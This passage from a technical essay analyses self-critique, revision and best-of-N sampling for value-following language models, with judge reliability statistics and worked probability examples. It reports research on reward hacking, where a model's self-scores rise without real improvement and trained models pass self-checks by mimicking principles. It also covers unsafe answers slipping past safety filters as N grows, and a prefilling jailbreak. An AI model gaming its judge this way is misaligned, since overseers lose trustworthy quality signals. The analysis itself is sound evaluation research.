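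For *Reflect*, Bell and colleagues recruited 50 people to rate answers on the same scale as the judge. The judge agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. This can happen when individual raters have their own quirks and the judge's ratings are closer to the average. If few of the rated answers were violations, the 81 to 89% agreement could be close to chance, as in the kappa example.

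The group also found that, on the ten principles, the judge's ratings differed from people's by an average of 1.03 points out of 5, while people's ratings differed from each other's by 0.94. On the twelve principles, the average difference was 0.71 between the judge and people and 1.09 between people. The threshold lies between 2 and 3, so a one-point difference is enough to decide whether many drafts get rewritten.

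These results apply to GPT-4.1, which scored the experiment. In *Reflect*, the ratings that trigger a revision come from the model that wrote the draft, which is usually weaker than GPT-4.1. In Reflect-Reasoning, people checked the evaluator, Claude Opus 4.8, but not the KEEP or REVISE decision. Of the three judges that people checked, only VIVALDI's also decides what to rewrite.

### A closer look at Reflect-Reasoning's judge

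Bell and colleagues hired 162 people for this check and gave each five comparisons. Across unseen principles, finance and medicine, 126 comparisons had a clear human majority. The judge preferred the trained model in 91.3% of them, counting ties as half, and the human majorities preferred it in 85.3%. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may be slightly biased, but the margins of error overlap.

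The overall figures hide a large difference between the two opponents. Adding up the results from the three fields gives:

| Trained model's opponent | Trained model's win rate, people | Trained model's win rate, judge | Judge agreed with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in the system prompt | 96.2% | 96.2% | 62 of 65 |
| Prompted reflection | 73.8% | 86.1% | 34 of 61 |

The judge and people gave the trained model the same win rate against the weaker opponent. Their win rates differed only in the comparison with prompted reflection, where both answers had been through a check and were often close in quality. People also found these cases hard. On unseen principles, a rater matched the other raters' most common choice 65.6% of the time, and only 43.3% of the time in finance.

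An acceptance judge faces the same difficulty, because a draft and its rewrite are usually similar. The judge's agreement with people in 34 of 61 cases is weak evidence that it can be trusted to choose between them. Based on the published win rates, a rule that always chose the trained model would have agreed with people in between 29 and 44 of those cases. The judge may have skill that this sample is too small to show.

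People preferred the trained model to prompted reflection, so its advantage is probably real, but it is likely smaller than the judge's win rates suggest.

An operator should test the judge on the subject it will be used for, as the results for law show. In legal comparisons between an answer from the trained model and one produced with a system prompt, the judge agreed with the human majority only 58.8% of the time, while a typical person agreed with the other raters 77.3% of the time. People could tell which answer followed the legal principles better, but the judge often chose differently, so Bell's group was right to leave law out of its main results.

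### When a model misses its own mistakes

Using the drafting model as its own judge is inexpensive, but whatever led it to write a bad answer may also lead it to approve that answer. Early research on mathematics and factual questions gave good reason to worry. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers without outside information about whether they were right. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice common-sense test, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

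The instruction to find problems in the previous answer probably caused part of that collapse in accuracy, because it encourages a model to abandon a correct choice, which is the same mistake as rewriting a good draft. Accuracy rose when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, but an operator rarely has those answers.

Huang's group also questioned some earlier successes. One Self-Refine task was to write a sentence with 20 to 30 given concepts, but the drafting prompt had not made it clear enough that every concept must appear. With a clearer prompt, the first drafts were better than the refined answers. This objection applies less to Bell's two methods, because the models already had the full list of principles when they wrote their drafts.

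Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reviewed research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). They found no convincing success when the feedback came only from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. Self-correction worked better with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or after extensive training. They concluded that the main obstacle is producing good feedback.

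Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors in either the user's message or the model's own earlier output, and measured how much less often the model corrected those in its own output. This shortfall, called the "blind spot", averaged 64.5% across 14 models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models seem to have been able to correct these errors but often didn't.

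Tsui links the blind spot to training examples that contain mostly polished answers and few corrections. Prompted methods such as *Reflect* may partly avoid it, because they present the finished draft in a new prompt and ask for an assessment. Reflect-Reasoning keeps the draft and the assessment in one output, where the blind spot should be strongest, but its training examples include many corrections. The trained models now have the opposite problem and revise nearly every draft.

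Results from mathematics apply only partly to values. A model often has to redo a calculation to check it, and may repeat the error, but it can check whether an answer includes a historical parallel just by looking for one. Other values are harder to check. A judge needs to know the right dose to tell that medical advice is dangerous, and needs to compare the advice with what the applicant said to recognise an invented job.

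The results for *Reflect* give a rough lower limit on how well models detect conflicts with values. Bell and colleagues revised a draft only when the model's own ratings flagged it, so any violation the method removed must have been in a flagged draft. GPT-4.1-mini's violations fell by 81% on the ten principles and 55% on the twelve. At least those shares were therefore in drafts it had flagged, though not necessarily because of those violations. Mistral's violations fell by only 27% on the twelve principles, and the totals don't show whether it missed the rest or detected them but failed to fix them.

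This is much better than the early results on mathematics would suggest, although the twelve principles are mostly about what an answer should include, which is relatively easy to check. The evidence supports self-checking for requirements visible in the answer, but the older warnings probably still apply to values that depend on facts the model may have wrong.

When Bell's group used models trained on earlier revisions to write the drafts for *Reflect*, the final answers were sometimes worse than those from an ordinary model. The group suggests that the trained models had learned the form of a good answer, including naming the principles, so their drafts passed the self-check without really following those principles. They did not test this explanation, but it fits a judge that responds more to a principle's wording than to its meaning.

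### When the score rises and the quality does not

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied how a rewriter adapts to its judge over several rounds. The same model edited essays and, in a separate role, scored them and gave feedback. Its scores drifted away from human judgements of the essays, and could keep rising while people saw little or no improvement.

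"Reward hacking" means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Here it happened through the feedback text alone, with no change to the model's parameters. Pan's group found that its severity depended on model size and on how much of the conversation the editor and judge shared. Using one model for both roles adds to the risk because both may have the same weaknesses. For example, a model that tends to score confident prose as good reasoning will write confident prose and then give it a high score.

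Several features of VIVALDI could encourage this. Its rewriter is told that the evaluator is strict and that a value counts only if it affects the recommendation. In the version that also repairs reasoning, the planner's instructions must be "strong enough that a value annotator would detect the value". These requirements are meant to prevent superficial mentions, but the prompt also makes detection by the judge an explicit goal. Rakshit and colleagues also used the same judge for the final scores, and their small human comparison could not confirm that a second rewrite helped.

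Reflect-Reasoning reduces the risk by using GPT models for feedback during training and another company's model, Claude, for the final evaluation, so a model that learned the GPT judges' quirks would not automatically score well with Claude. Even so, Claude's preference for the trained model over prompted reflection was 12 points stronger than people's. The trained model's longer answers may explain part of the difference, as may chance, since there were only 61 comparisons.

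The written critique isn't enough to show whether a revision is an improvement. Bell's group warns that a model might learn to produce answers that satisfy the judge but don't result from the stated reasoning. Even when a critique is sensible, an operator still has to check that the new answer makes the change the critique describes.

### Using a second judge, audits and a held-out judge

The simplest precaution is to have a different model confirm each flag before any rewriting. In the example with 1,000 drafts, if a second judge were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, requiring both to flag a draft would lead to rewrites of about 16 of the 18 violations the first judge flagged and only 2 or 3 of the 49 good drafts it flagged. The share of unnecessary rewrites would fall from 73% to about 13%, but the check would require 67 extra judgements and miss about two more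 violations.

Assuming that the two judges make independent errors is probably optimistic, because language models may have been trained on similar text and apply similar standards for a good answer. If the second judge repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 25 good drafts would still go to the rewriter and 60% of rewrites would be unnecessary. This overlap matters more than whether the models come from different companies, and an operator can estimate it by having people label a few hundred drafts and counting how often both models make the same mistake.

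Human audits are most efficient on flagged drafts. In the example, a person could read all 67 and count the unnecessary rewrites. Missed violations are much harder to find, because only 2 of the 933 drafts that passed contain one. A random sample of 100 would include neither about 80% of the time, and the operator might wrongly conclude that the judge misses nothing. Auditors should spend more time on drafts that only just passed, subjects where a mistake would be serious, and user complaints, while keeping a small random sample to catch problems they didn't expect.

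The auditors need clear rules as well. People agreed only 52.2% of the time on which financial answer was better, so one person's verdict is a poor standard for those answers. Two or three auditors should judge the same answers independently, and where they often disagree, the principle probably needs changing more than the model does. Bell and colleagues note that their annotators and judge model were all based in the United States, so readers elsewhere might interpret the same principles differently.

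A held-out judge, one that never guides a rewrite or chooses a replacement, can show when the working judge's scores no longer reflect real improvement. If the working judge's scores rise every round but the held-out judge's scores stop rising after the first, the later rounds are probably not worth running. The operator must not keep adjusting the prompts until the held-out judge approves the results, because the prompts would then be tuned to that judge too. The operator also needs to compare its verdicts with people's occasionally, because a model that plays no part in the rewriting can still give high scores for the same superficial features.

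## How many candidates are needed

Instead of repairing a flawed draft, a system can ask the model for several independent answers to the same request and show one that the judge accepts. Each extra candidate uses more tokens and, if the judge is imperfect, adds another chance of accepting a bad answer, so the operator has to decide when to stop generating them.

### The basic count

Suppose each candidate is acceptable with probability p and the judge never makes a mistake. All n candidates fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep that probability at or below d, the system needs

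n ≥ ln(d) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a 99% chance of finding an acceptable answer, d is 0.01. This requires 7 candidates if half of them are acceptable, 21 if a fifth are, and 90 if one in twenty is. At p = 0.2, raising the chance from 90% to 99% takes ten more candidates, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% takes another ten.

These numbers are limits, and a system can typically use fewer candidates by checking each one as it arrives and stopping at the first good one. At p = 0.2, this takes about five attempts on average. Generating all 21 at once is faster but wastes most of them.

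The formula also assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. This is reasonable for a single prompt, because the model writes each answer separately. Word choice must include some randomness, though, or the candidates will be nearly identical.

### Why an average rate misleads

The probability p can differ greatly between prompts. A model might answer the CV question honestly half the time but almost never follow a principle that conflicts with its training.

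Suppose half of an operator's prompts have p = 0.4 and the other half have p = 0. The average is 0.2, so the formula gives 21 candidates for a 1% failure rate. But the system will nearly always succeed on the first half and never on the second, so it will fail on about 50% of all prompts, and even a thousand candidates would not noticeably lower that rate.

Milder variation in p also raises the number of candidates needed. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average is 0.5 and the formula suggests 7 candidates. But the average chance that all n candidates fail is then 1 ÷ (n + 1), so 99% success takes 99 candidates. When p varies, using its average always gives too low a count, because easy prompts soon reach nearly 100% success and can't make up for the hard ones.

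*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama 3 8B solved mathematics problems in 27% of attempts on average. If all 128 problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would include a correct answer for 96% of them. With the success rates measured for each problem, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

Adding candidates from a second model helps only if that model does better on the prompts where the first one fails. In Iyengar's data, the success rates of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80, so the two models mostly failed on the same problems. For stated values, changing the prompt may add more useful variety than a second model does, for example by quoting the principle the earlier candidates broke.

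### When the judge accepts bad candidates

Let t be the share of good candidates that the judge accepts, and let f now be the share of bad ones it accepts. A random candidate is both good and accepted with probability pt, and both bad and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The first accepted candidate is therefore good with probability

pt ÷ [pt + (1 − p)f]

With p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, this is 0.18 ÷ 0.22, or about 82%. Drawing more candidates makes the judge more likely to accept one, but the accepted answer will still be bad about 18% of the time.

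Accepting bad answers lowers the ceiling much more than rejecting good ones, because the system can try again after a rejection, whereas the user sees whatever the judge accepts. Raising t to 1 would lift the ceiling only from 82% to 83%, but lowering f to 0.01 would lift it to 96%. The ceiling also depends on the prompt. With the original judge, it is 95% at p = 0.5 and 49% at p = 0.05, so an accepted answer is least likely to be good on the prompts that need the most candidates.

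With a limit of N candidates, the system may also find nothing to accept. Iyengar derives the chance of showing a good answer, which is the ceiling multiplied by the chance of accepting anything:

[pt ÷ s] × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ], where s = pt + (1 − p)f

The table applies this formula with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 to two sets of prompts. In the first set, every prompt has p = 0.2. In the second, half have p = 0.4 and half have p = 0. In the remaining cases, the judge rejects every candidate and the system has to refuse or hand the request to a person.

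| Limit N | Good answer shown, equal prompts | Bad answer shown, equal prompts | Good answer shown, mixed prompts | Bad answer shown, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4% | 18% | 4% |
| 5 | 58% | 13% | 42% | 15% |
| 10 | 75% | 17% | 46% | 24% |
| 21 | 81% | 18% | 46% | 37% |

These two sets would give the same results in a test with one candidate per prompt, but with 21 candidates the mixed set produces twice as many bad answers as the equal one. This is because an extra candidate on an impossible prompt can only change the result from a refusal to a bad answer.

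After the judge rejects five candidates in a row on the mixed set, there is a 90% chance that the prompt is one of the impossible ones. If the judge then accepts the sixth candidate, there is only a 42% chance that the candidate is good. Treating the sixth acceptance as if it were as reliable as the first would greatly overstate that chance.

### Evidence from imperfect tests

Researchers first studied this problem carefully in programming, where they use tests to judge solutions. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write many solutions to each task and accepted the first that passed the standard tests. They then ran much more thorough tests to find accepted solutions that were wrong.

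Weaker models produced more of these false successes. For some models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many passing solutions were wrong. The wrong solutions also tended to be worse in other ways, such as following naming instructions less often.

The researchers then gave each correct solution 1 point and subtracted a penalty for each wrong solution that was accepted. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. False successes became more common with more attempts because the models solved the easy tasks early, leaving the hard ones, as in the mixed set of prompts above.

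The exact limits may not carry over to stated values, because a judge of honesty or tone will certainly reject some good answers, while the standard tests never rejected a correct solution. The best limit also varied a lot between models when the cost was low. But the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any judge that accepts some bad answers.

Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote can lower the ceiling. Suppose 10% of bad candidates pass on 60% of calls and the rest never pass, while good candidates pass on 90% of calls. With one call, f is 0.06 and t is 0.9. With a majority vote over very many calls, t rises to 1, but f also rises to 0.10 because the bad candidates that pass on most calls now almost always win the vote. At p = 0.2, the ceiling falls from 79% to 71%.

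Iyengar proves that repeated judging lowers the ceiling whenever it multiplies f by a larger factor than t. Real model judges met this condition on one set of mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions. On the mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges, so a panel of different models would have had much the same problem.

### Best-of-N and distance from the original model

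In best-of-N, the model writes N candidates, the judge scores each one instead of giving a yes or no, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If many candidates can share the top score, as on a scale from 1 to 5, there is again a limit to how much adding candidates can improve reliability. According to Iyengar's analysis, as N grows, the chance of showing a good answer approaches the share of top-scoring candidates that are good. If 10% of the answers rated 5 break a principle, more candidates won't bring the failure rate below 10%.

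Choosing the best of N answers also changes how likely the system is to give each answer. Researchers measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original model gives answer y with probability P(y) and best-of-N gives it with probability Q(y), the divergence is the average of ln[Q(y) ÷ P(y)] over the answers that best-of-N gives. It is 0 when the probabilities are the same.

The standard formula comes from a short calculation. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given one. For a single random answer, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of N, the density of u is N × uᴺ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at that rank. The average of ln(u) for the best of N is −1/N, so the average logarithm of this factor is

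ln(N) − (N − 1) ÷ N

Many papers treated this as the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The bound is close when every possible answer is very unlikely, as with long texts, but can be far too high when the model often gives the same answer. In the paper's simplest example, a model has two equally likely answers and the judge prefers one of them. Best-of-N can at most give the preferred answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln(2), or about 0.69, however large N is.

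They also proved that, if a tie counts as half a win, best-of-N beats a fresh answer from the original model in at most N ÷ (N + 1) of comparisons by the same judge. The fresh answer is one of N + 1 answers from the same model, so it has at least a one in N + 1 chance of winning.

| N | Upper bound on divergence | Exact divergence, two-answer example | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
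| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 98.5% |

Beirami and colleagues take a small divergence to mean that the model has largely kept its capabilities. This is sensible as a statement about drift, but the divergence doesn't measure helpfulness. The bound depends only on N, the number of candidates, so it would be the same whether the judge rewarded honesty, length or flattery. For 64 candidates the bound is 3.17, even if the system keeps the worst answer instead of the best.

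Best-of-N can make any kind of answer at most N times as likely as it was from the original model. If the original model gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 answers, best-of-4 gives it at most 4 times in 10,000, even with a terrible judge. With N = 64, the limit rises to 64 in 10,000.

Stopping at the first answer above a fixed score uses fewer candidates but drifts further from the model's original distribution. If 40% of answers pass the threshold, the system needs 2.5 candidates on average and wins 80% of comparisons, with a divergence of 0.92. Best-of-4 uses four candidates and wins at most 80%, but its divergence is at most 0.64. The threshold suits an operator who mainly wants to save tokens, and it can also carry a statistical guarantee if calibrated properly.

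### Why quality can fall as N grows

The win rates in the table are based on the judge's own assessments. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied how errors in a judge's scores affect the true quality of the selected answer. Their results depend on two quantities. The first, ε, is the judge's typical error on ordinary answers from the model, measured as the square root of the average squared error. The second, coverage (C), compares the model with an ideal system that the operator would like to match. It is the ideal system's probability of giving an answer divided by the model's, averaged over the ideal system's answers.

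If the ideal system gives only acceptable answers, in the same proportions as the model does, each acceptable answer is 1/p times as likely as it is from the model, so the coverage C is 1/p. A model with p = 0.2 therefore has a coverage of 5. Despite the name, high coverage is bad, because it means the model rarely writes what the ideal system would.

For quality scores between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N falls short of the ideal system by at most roughly

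C × ln(1/ε) ÷ N + ε × √N

as long as N is large enough relative to C. The first term shrinks as N grows, because the model has more chances to write a good answer. The second grows because the search also has more chances to find an answer that the judge overrates. With C = 5 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, the sum is 0.82 at N = 30, 0.25 at N = 280 and 0.71 at N = 5,000. The numbers shouldn't be taken literally, but the shape is informative. A judge can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the few answers that it scores highest, and a large N finds exactly those.

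The group also constructed cases in which the loss does grow with √N, because an upper bound alone would not prove that quality falls. In other cases, even the best choice of N leaves a loss proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method has a loss proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much the system can favour any one answer. It draws N candidates and finds a cutoff λ such that the average of

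max[(score − λ) ÷ β, 0]

over the candidates is 1. This quantity is each candidate's weight. The method then goes through the candidates and accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight, so a high score helps but doesn't guarantee selection. The operator sets β, and a larger value keeps the system closer to the original model. Because the scores have a maximum, no answer can become more than a fixed number of times as likely as before, however large N is. The group proves that, with a suitable β, this achieves the best possible rate, and that its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

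They tested both methods on mathematics and chemistry questions with up to 8,192 candidates. The table shows the percentage change in Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on school mathematics, compared with a single answer, using four reward models as judges.

| Judge | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 ± 1.1 | +0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 ± 1.1 | +5.6 ± 0.9 |
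| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 ± 1.0 | +12.0 ± 0.9 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 ± 1.0 | +12.4 ± 0.9 |

With the weakest judge, thousands of extra candidates made the answers worse than no search. With the two strongest judges, the methods did about equally well. The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers chose its best β but kept N fixed at 8,192 for best-of-N. A smaller N would have avoided some of the loss with the weakest judge. On this evidence, using a better judge helps much more than using a more sophisticated method to choose among the candidates it rates highly.

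### A dispute about what counts as optimal

A year later, one of the same researchers co-wrote a paper with a more favourable result. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the two papers define quality and error differently.

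| Assumption or result | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average quality | Winning comparisons with the original model's answers |
| Judge's error | Average squared error of its scores | How often it ranks two ordinary answers wrongly |
| Distance from the ideal system | Average ratio of probabilities | Part of the ideal system's probability that exceeds M times the model's |
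| Best-of-N with a well-chosen N | Not optimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Very large N | Can reduce quality | Can reduce quality |

Sriraman and Block have good reasons for their choices. People usually train judges on comparisons between answers, not on true numerical scores, which may not exist. Doubling every score would also greatly change the squared error without changing which candidate best-of-N picks.

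A win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are. Suppose a system gives slightly better advice than the original model in 99% of cases and dangerous advice in the other 1%. It wins 99% of comparisons, but most operators would reject it. The cases that make best-of-N look poor in the 2025 analysis involve such rare answers with extreme quality scores, which barely affect the win rate. The win rate is a reasonable goal for a principle about tone, but average quality is a better one for medical safety or honesty, provided the scores reflect how serious each violation is.

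The disagreement mostly disappears when rewards are either right or wrong. Huang and colleagues had already found that best-of-N is nearly optimal in that case, and they suggest this is why their own method did not outperform it more clearly on mathematics. Many rules for assistants are nearly as clear-cut. For example, the CV advice either tells the applicant to lie or doesn't.

Sriraman and Block also propose a simpler protection against large N. The system draws N candidates and picks one at random from the top 1/M of them. With N = 64 and M = 8, it picks from the best eight. If M stays at 8, increasing N estimates the top eighth more accurately without selecting more extreme candidates. The operator still has to choose M. The main results are proofs with no experiments, so it is unclear how much this helps in practice.

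An operator can't use either theory to choose N, because both leave out constant factors and the operator doesn't know C or the ideal system. The later bound includes N times the judge's ranking error, and judges of stated values disagree with people on roughly a quarter of comparisons. At that rate the bound exceeds 1 with only four candidates, so it guarantees nothing, even though best-of-4 may work well.

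### Measured results on safety

Most published curves for large numbers of candidates come from mathematics and code. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for safety. It studies a common arrangement in which a safety filter removes candidates it classifies as unsafe and a reward model picks the best of the rest.

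In experiments with language models, the system more often chose unsafe answers that had passed the filter as the number of candidates (N) grew. Mathematical bounds show that the outcome depends on how the reward model scores the answers the filter accepts. A larger N makes the system less safe if unsafe answers are more common among the very highest scores, and can make it safer if safe answers are more common there.

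Some unsafe answers pass the filter, and the reward model then ranks the accepted candidates. Choosing among these at random would keep the share of unsafe answers constant as N grew. But a reward model that gives high scores to detailed, compliant answers may rank the unsafe ones higher, since a full answer to a harmful request often looks more helpful than a cautious one. Wachi and colleagues separated the effects of the filter and the reward model, and found that the increase in unsafe answers came from unsafe candidates outranking all the safe ones more often as N grew.

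By their theory, if 1% of the model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer, best-of-100 shows an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time, and best-of-500 does so 99% of the time. An operator could test the filter on thousands of ordinary answers, find it 99% accurate and still miss this problem. Limiting how strongly the system favours high scores, as Huang's group does, reduces the added risk from generating more candidates but can't remove unsafe answers that the filter has accepted.

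*Saffron-1* (2025) reports a more encouraging result with a different kind of search, which explores several continuations while the model is still writing. The test used an attack that writes the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue. On one set of harmful requests, a fairly small search, with a width of 16, cut the attack's success rate from 89.7% to 49.7%. A width of 16 is not the same as 16 complete candidates, so the result doesn't show what best-of-16 would achieve.

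### More candidates or another revision

Independent candidates and revision rounds compete for the same budget. Let r be the chance that one revision repairs a failed answer, and suppose a revision costs k times as much as another candidate. With an accurate judge, spending the money on revision is better when

r > 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

VIVALDI's call counts give an estimate of k. Each round takes four model calls, not counting those that label the draft, while a new candidate would take three, one to write it and two to label it. If all calls use the same compute, k is 4/3, and at p = 0.2 a revision has to succeed more than 26% of the time. If a revision uses three times as much compute as a new candidate, because the prompts are longer, the threshold rises to 49%.

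The threshold depends even more on p. With k = 3, revision needs an 88% success rate if half of all candidates are acceptable, but only 14% if one in twenty is acceptable. If the model never writes an acceptable answer to a prompt unaided, any revision that sometimes works is better than any number of new candidates. The value of p should be the success rate on prompts where the first draft failed, which is usually lower than the overall rate.

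There is little direct evidence comparing revision with best-of-N on stated values at equal compute. VIVALDI and *Reflect* both clearly improved answers in one round, and VIVALDI's second round added less than its first, but these results don't show how much best-of-N would have improved answers with the same number of tokens. Iyengar cites 2024 work by Snell and colleagues that divided computation between search and revision according to each question's estimated difficulty. This seems better than using one method for every prompt.

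If the model only sometimes invents a job for the CV applicant, a second candidate can fix the problem with little extra compute. If it breaks the same principle every time, it needs a critique that points to the problem. Independent candidates can also be generated at the same time, so the user waits less than for several rounds of revision, but starting over loses whatever was good in the draft.

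A mixed policy could draw two or three candidates, show the first that the judge accepts, and revise the best one if the judge rejects them all. This uses little compute on easy prompts and avoids drawing dozens of candidates on prompts where none will be good.

### Choosing N from a pilot

An operator can choose the number of candidates by testing the system on a sample of real prompts. Iyengar's pilots typically use 8 to 64 candidates per task. For stated values, 100 prompts with 20 candidates each would be a reasonable start. The sample should have the same proportion of hard prompts as real use, because those prompts largely determine the result.

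The judge then accepts or rejects each of the 2,000 candidates, and people check those it accepts. Checking those is enough to estimate what users would see, because the system never shows a rejected candidate. If the judge accepts 22%, as in the example with p = 0.2, people read 440 answers instead of 2,000. They should still read a small sample of the rejected ones to find out whether the model writes too few good answers or the judge rejects too many of them.

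To estimate the effect of a limit such as N = 5, the operator shuffles the 20 candidates for each prompt, looks at the first five, and records whether the first accepted one is good or bad, or whether none was accepted. The average over many shuffles and all prompts gives one point on the curve. Stroebl and colleagues used this method with 200 candidates per task and 1,000 random orders. For best-of-N, the operator records the highest-scoring candidate instead, and people have to check every candidate that could win.

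The method never uses an average p, so it avoids the error of treating all prompts alike. But it can't show what happens beyond 20 candidates. A prompt with p = 0.1 produces no good answers among 20 about 12% of the time, so finding none doesn't mean p is zero. Extending the curve requires a statistical model of how p varies across prompts. Iyengar found that such a model predicted better than simple curve fitting when judge errors limited success, but not when the system picked the highest-scoring answer.

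The next step is to put a value on each outcome. If a good answer is worth 1, a bad one costs c and each candidate costs k, the operator should choose the N that maximises

share of good answers − c × share of bad answers − k × average number of candidates

This calculation gives a refusal a value of 0, which an operator may want to change. For the mixed set of prompts in the earlier table, if candidates are almost free to generate and a bad answer does as much harm as a good one does good, the best limit is 5 candidates. If a bad answer does four times as much harm, the best limit is 1. The basic formula gives 21, which would be a poor choice in both cases.

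The operator should then check the chosen N on prompts that were not in the pilot. With 100 prompts, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring values of N are weak evidence, and the smaller N is usually the safer choice. On new tasks, Iyengar's planner, which also chooses among models and judging rules, came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. An error that affects all the options equally does not change the planner's choice, because the planner only has to rank them correctly.

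*Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) uses a pilot to decide how to divide further sampling among questions when estimating a whole curve. It treats generating answers as the main cost. When answers are checked against stated values, human checking will often cost more than generation, and the operator may do better to add prompts than to add candidates per prompt.

A new pilot is needed when the model changes. A better model will probably raise p, which allows a smaller N, but its remaining mistakes may be harder for the judge to catch. On three sets of programming tasks, Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong answers passed the tests more often than weaker models' wrong answers did.

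## How much of the original answer survives

Replacing a draft with a new candidate discards all of it, including the good advice. Rewriting the draft should keep that advice, but can lose much of it without anyone noticing.

In one of the sample conversations that Bell and colleagues published for *Reflect*, the revision removes most of the original answer. A student asks for more ways to take notes in lectures, and Claude Haiku 3.5 drafts four methods with instructions for each. The instructions for the Cornell method, for example, are to divide the page into three, put the main notes in the largest part, write questions in the left margin and summarise the lecture at the bottom. The model then gives the draft 2 out of 5 on a principle about local resources. Its revision keeps roughly the first line of each method and replaces the rest with suggestions to visit the campus learning centre,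 the tutoring centre or the library, despite an instruction in the critique to keep the educational content. A judge that scores only the principles would probably count this as an improvement, although the student learns much less about taking notes.

### Why perfect preservation is the wrong target

In the CV case, the replacement should remove the lie but keep the advice to open with skills, list jobs in reverse order and keep the wording brief. Most measures compare the replacement with the entire draft, so they penalise removing the lie as well as losing good advice.

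Edit distance shows the problem most clearly. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the draft and subtracting the result from 1 gives a preservation score. Suppose the CV draft has 600 characters, 90 of them in the sentence about the invented job. With rough but realistic distances, the possible replacements score as follows:

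| Replacement | Characters changed | Score | Honest | Explains the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged draft | 0 | 1.00 | No | Falsely |
| Invented job reworded as "consulting" | 30 | 0.95 | No | Falsely |
| False sentence deleted | 90 | 0.85 | Yes | No |
| False sentence replaced with truthful advice | 120 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| One-line refusal | 560 | 0.07 | Yes | No |

The two dishonest versions get the highest scores, and the most useful one scores below a simple deletion. Edit distance also doesn't measure changes in meaning. Removing "not" changes only a few characters but can reverse the advice.

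Embedding similarity is less affected by rewording. A model converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists. But the false sentence and its truthful replacement are both about explaining a gap in a CV, so they would probably count as similar. In a long answer, losing one important sentence may barely change the score.

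Entailment gives more information because it has a direction. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first would have to accept the second. If the draft doesn't entail the replacement, the replacement contains something new, which may be invented. If the replacement doesn't entail the draft, it has lost some content. Deleting the false sentence fails only the check for lost content. The truthful edit fails both, because it drops the lie and adds advice about career breaks. Low entailment therefore doesn't show whether a repair is good or bad.

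An operator could instead split the draft into pieces of advice, exclude those that conflict with the stated values, and calculate the share of the rest that the replacement entails. The CV draft has three good pieces. The deletion and the truthful edit would each score 3 out of 3, and the bare refusal would score 0. New content would need a separate check for accuracy and for conflicts with other principles. This method takes more work than giving a single score, but the judge has usually identified the bad part already.

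For answers with a predictable structure, a specialised comparison can be better still. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, studied how models edit documents in 52 fields and wrote a separate comparison program for each. The recipe program lowers the score sharply if 200 g of butter becomes 800 g, but ignores a change from 200 g to 0.2 kg. General-purpose measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, explained at most 25% of the variation in these scores. A medical assistant could use a similar program to compare doses and units before and after a rewrite.

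Asking people which answer they prefer avoids defining preservation, but their choice combines judgments of accuracy, tone, completeness and length. People may prefer a replacement that lost something important if it gained something more noticeable. Length matters here because Reflect-Reasoning's final answers were on average twice as long as those from prompted reflection.

### Scoring correction and preservation together

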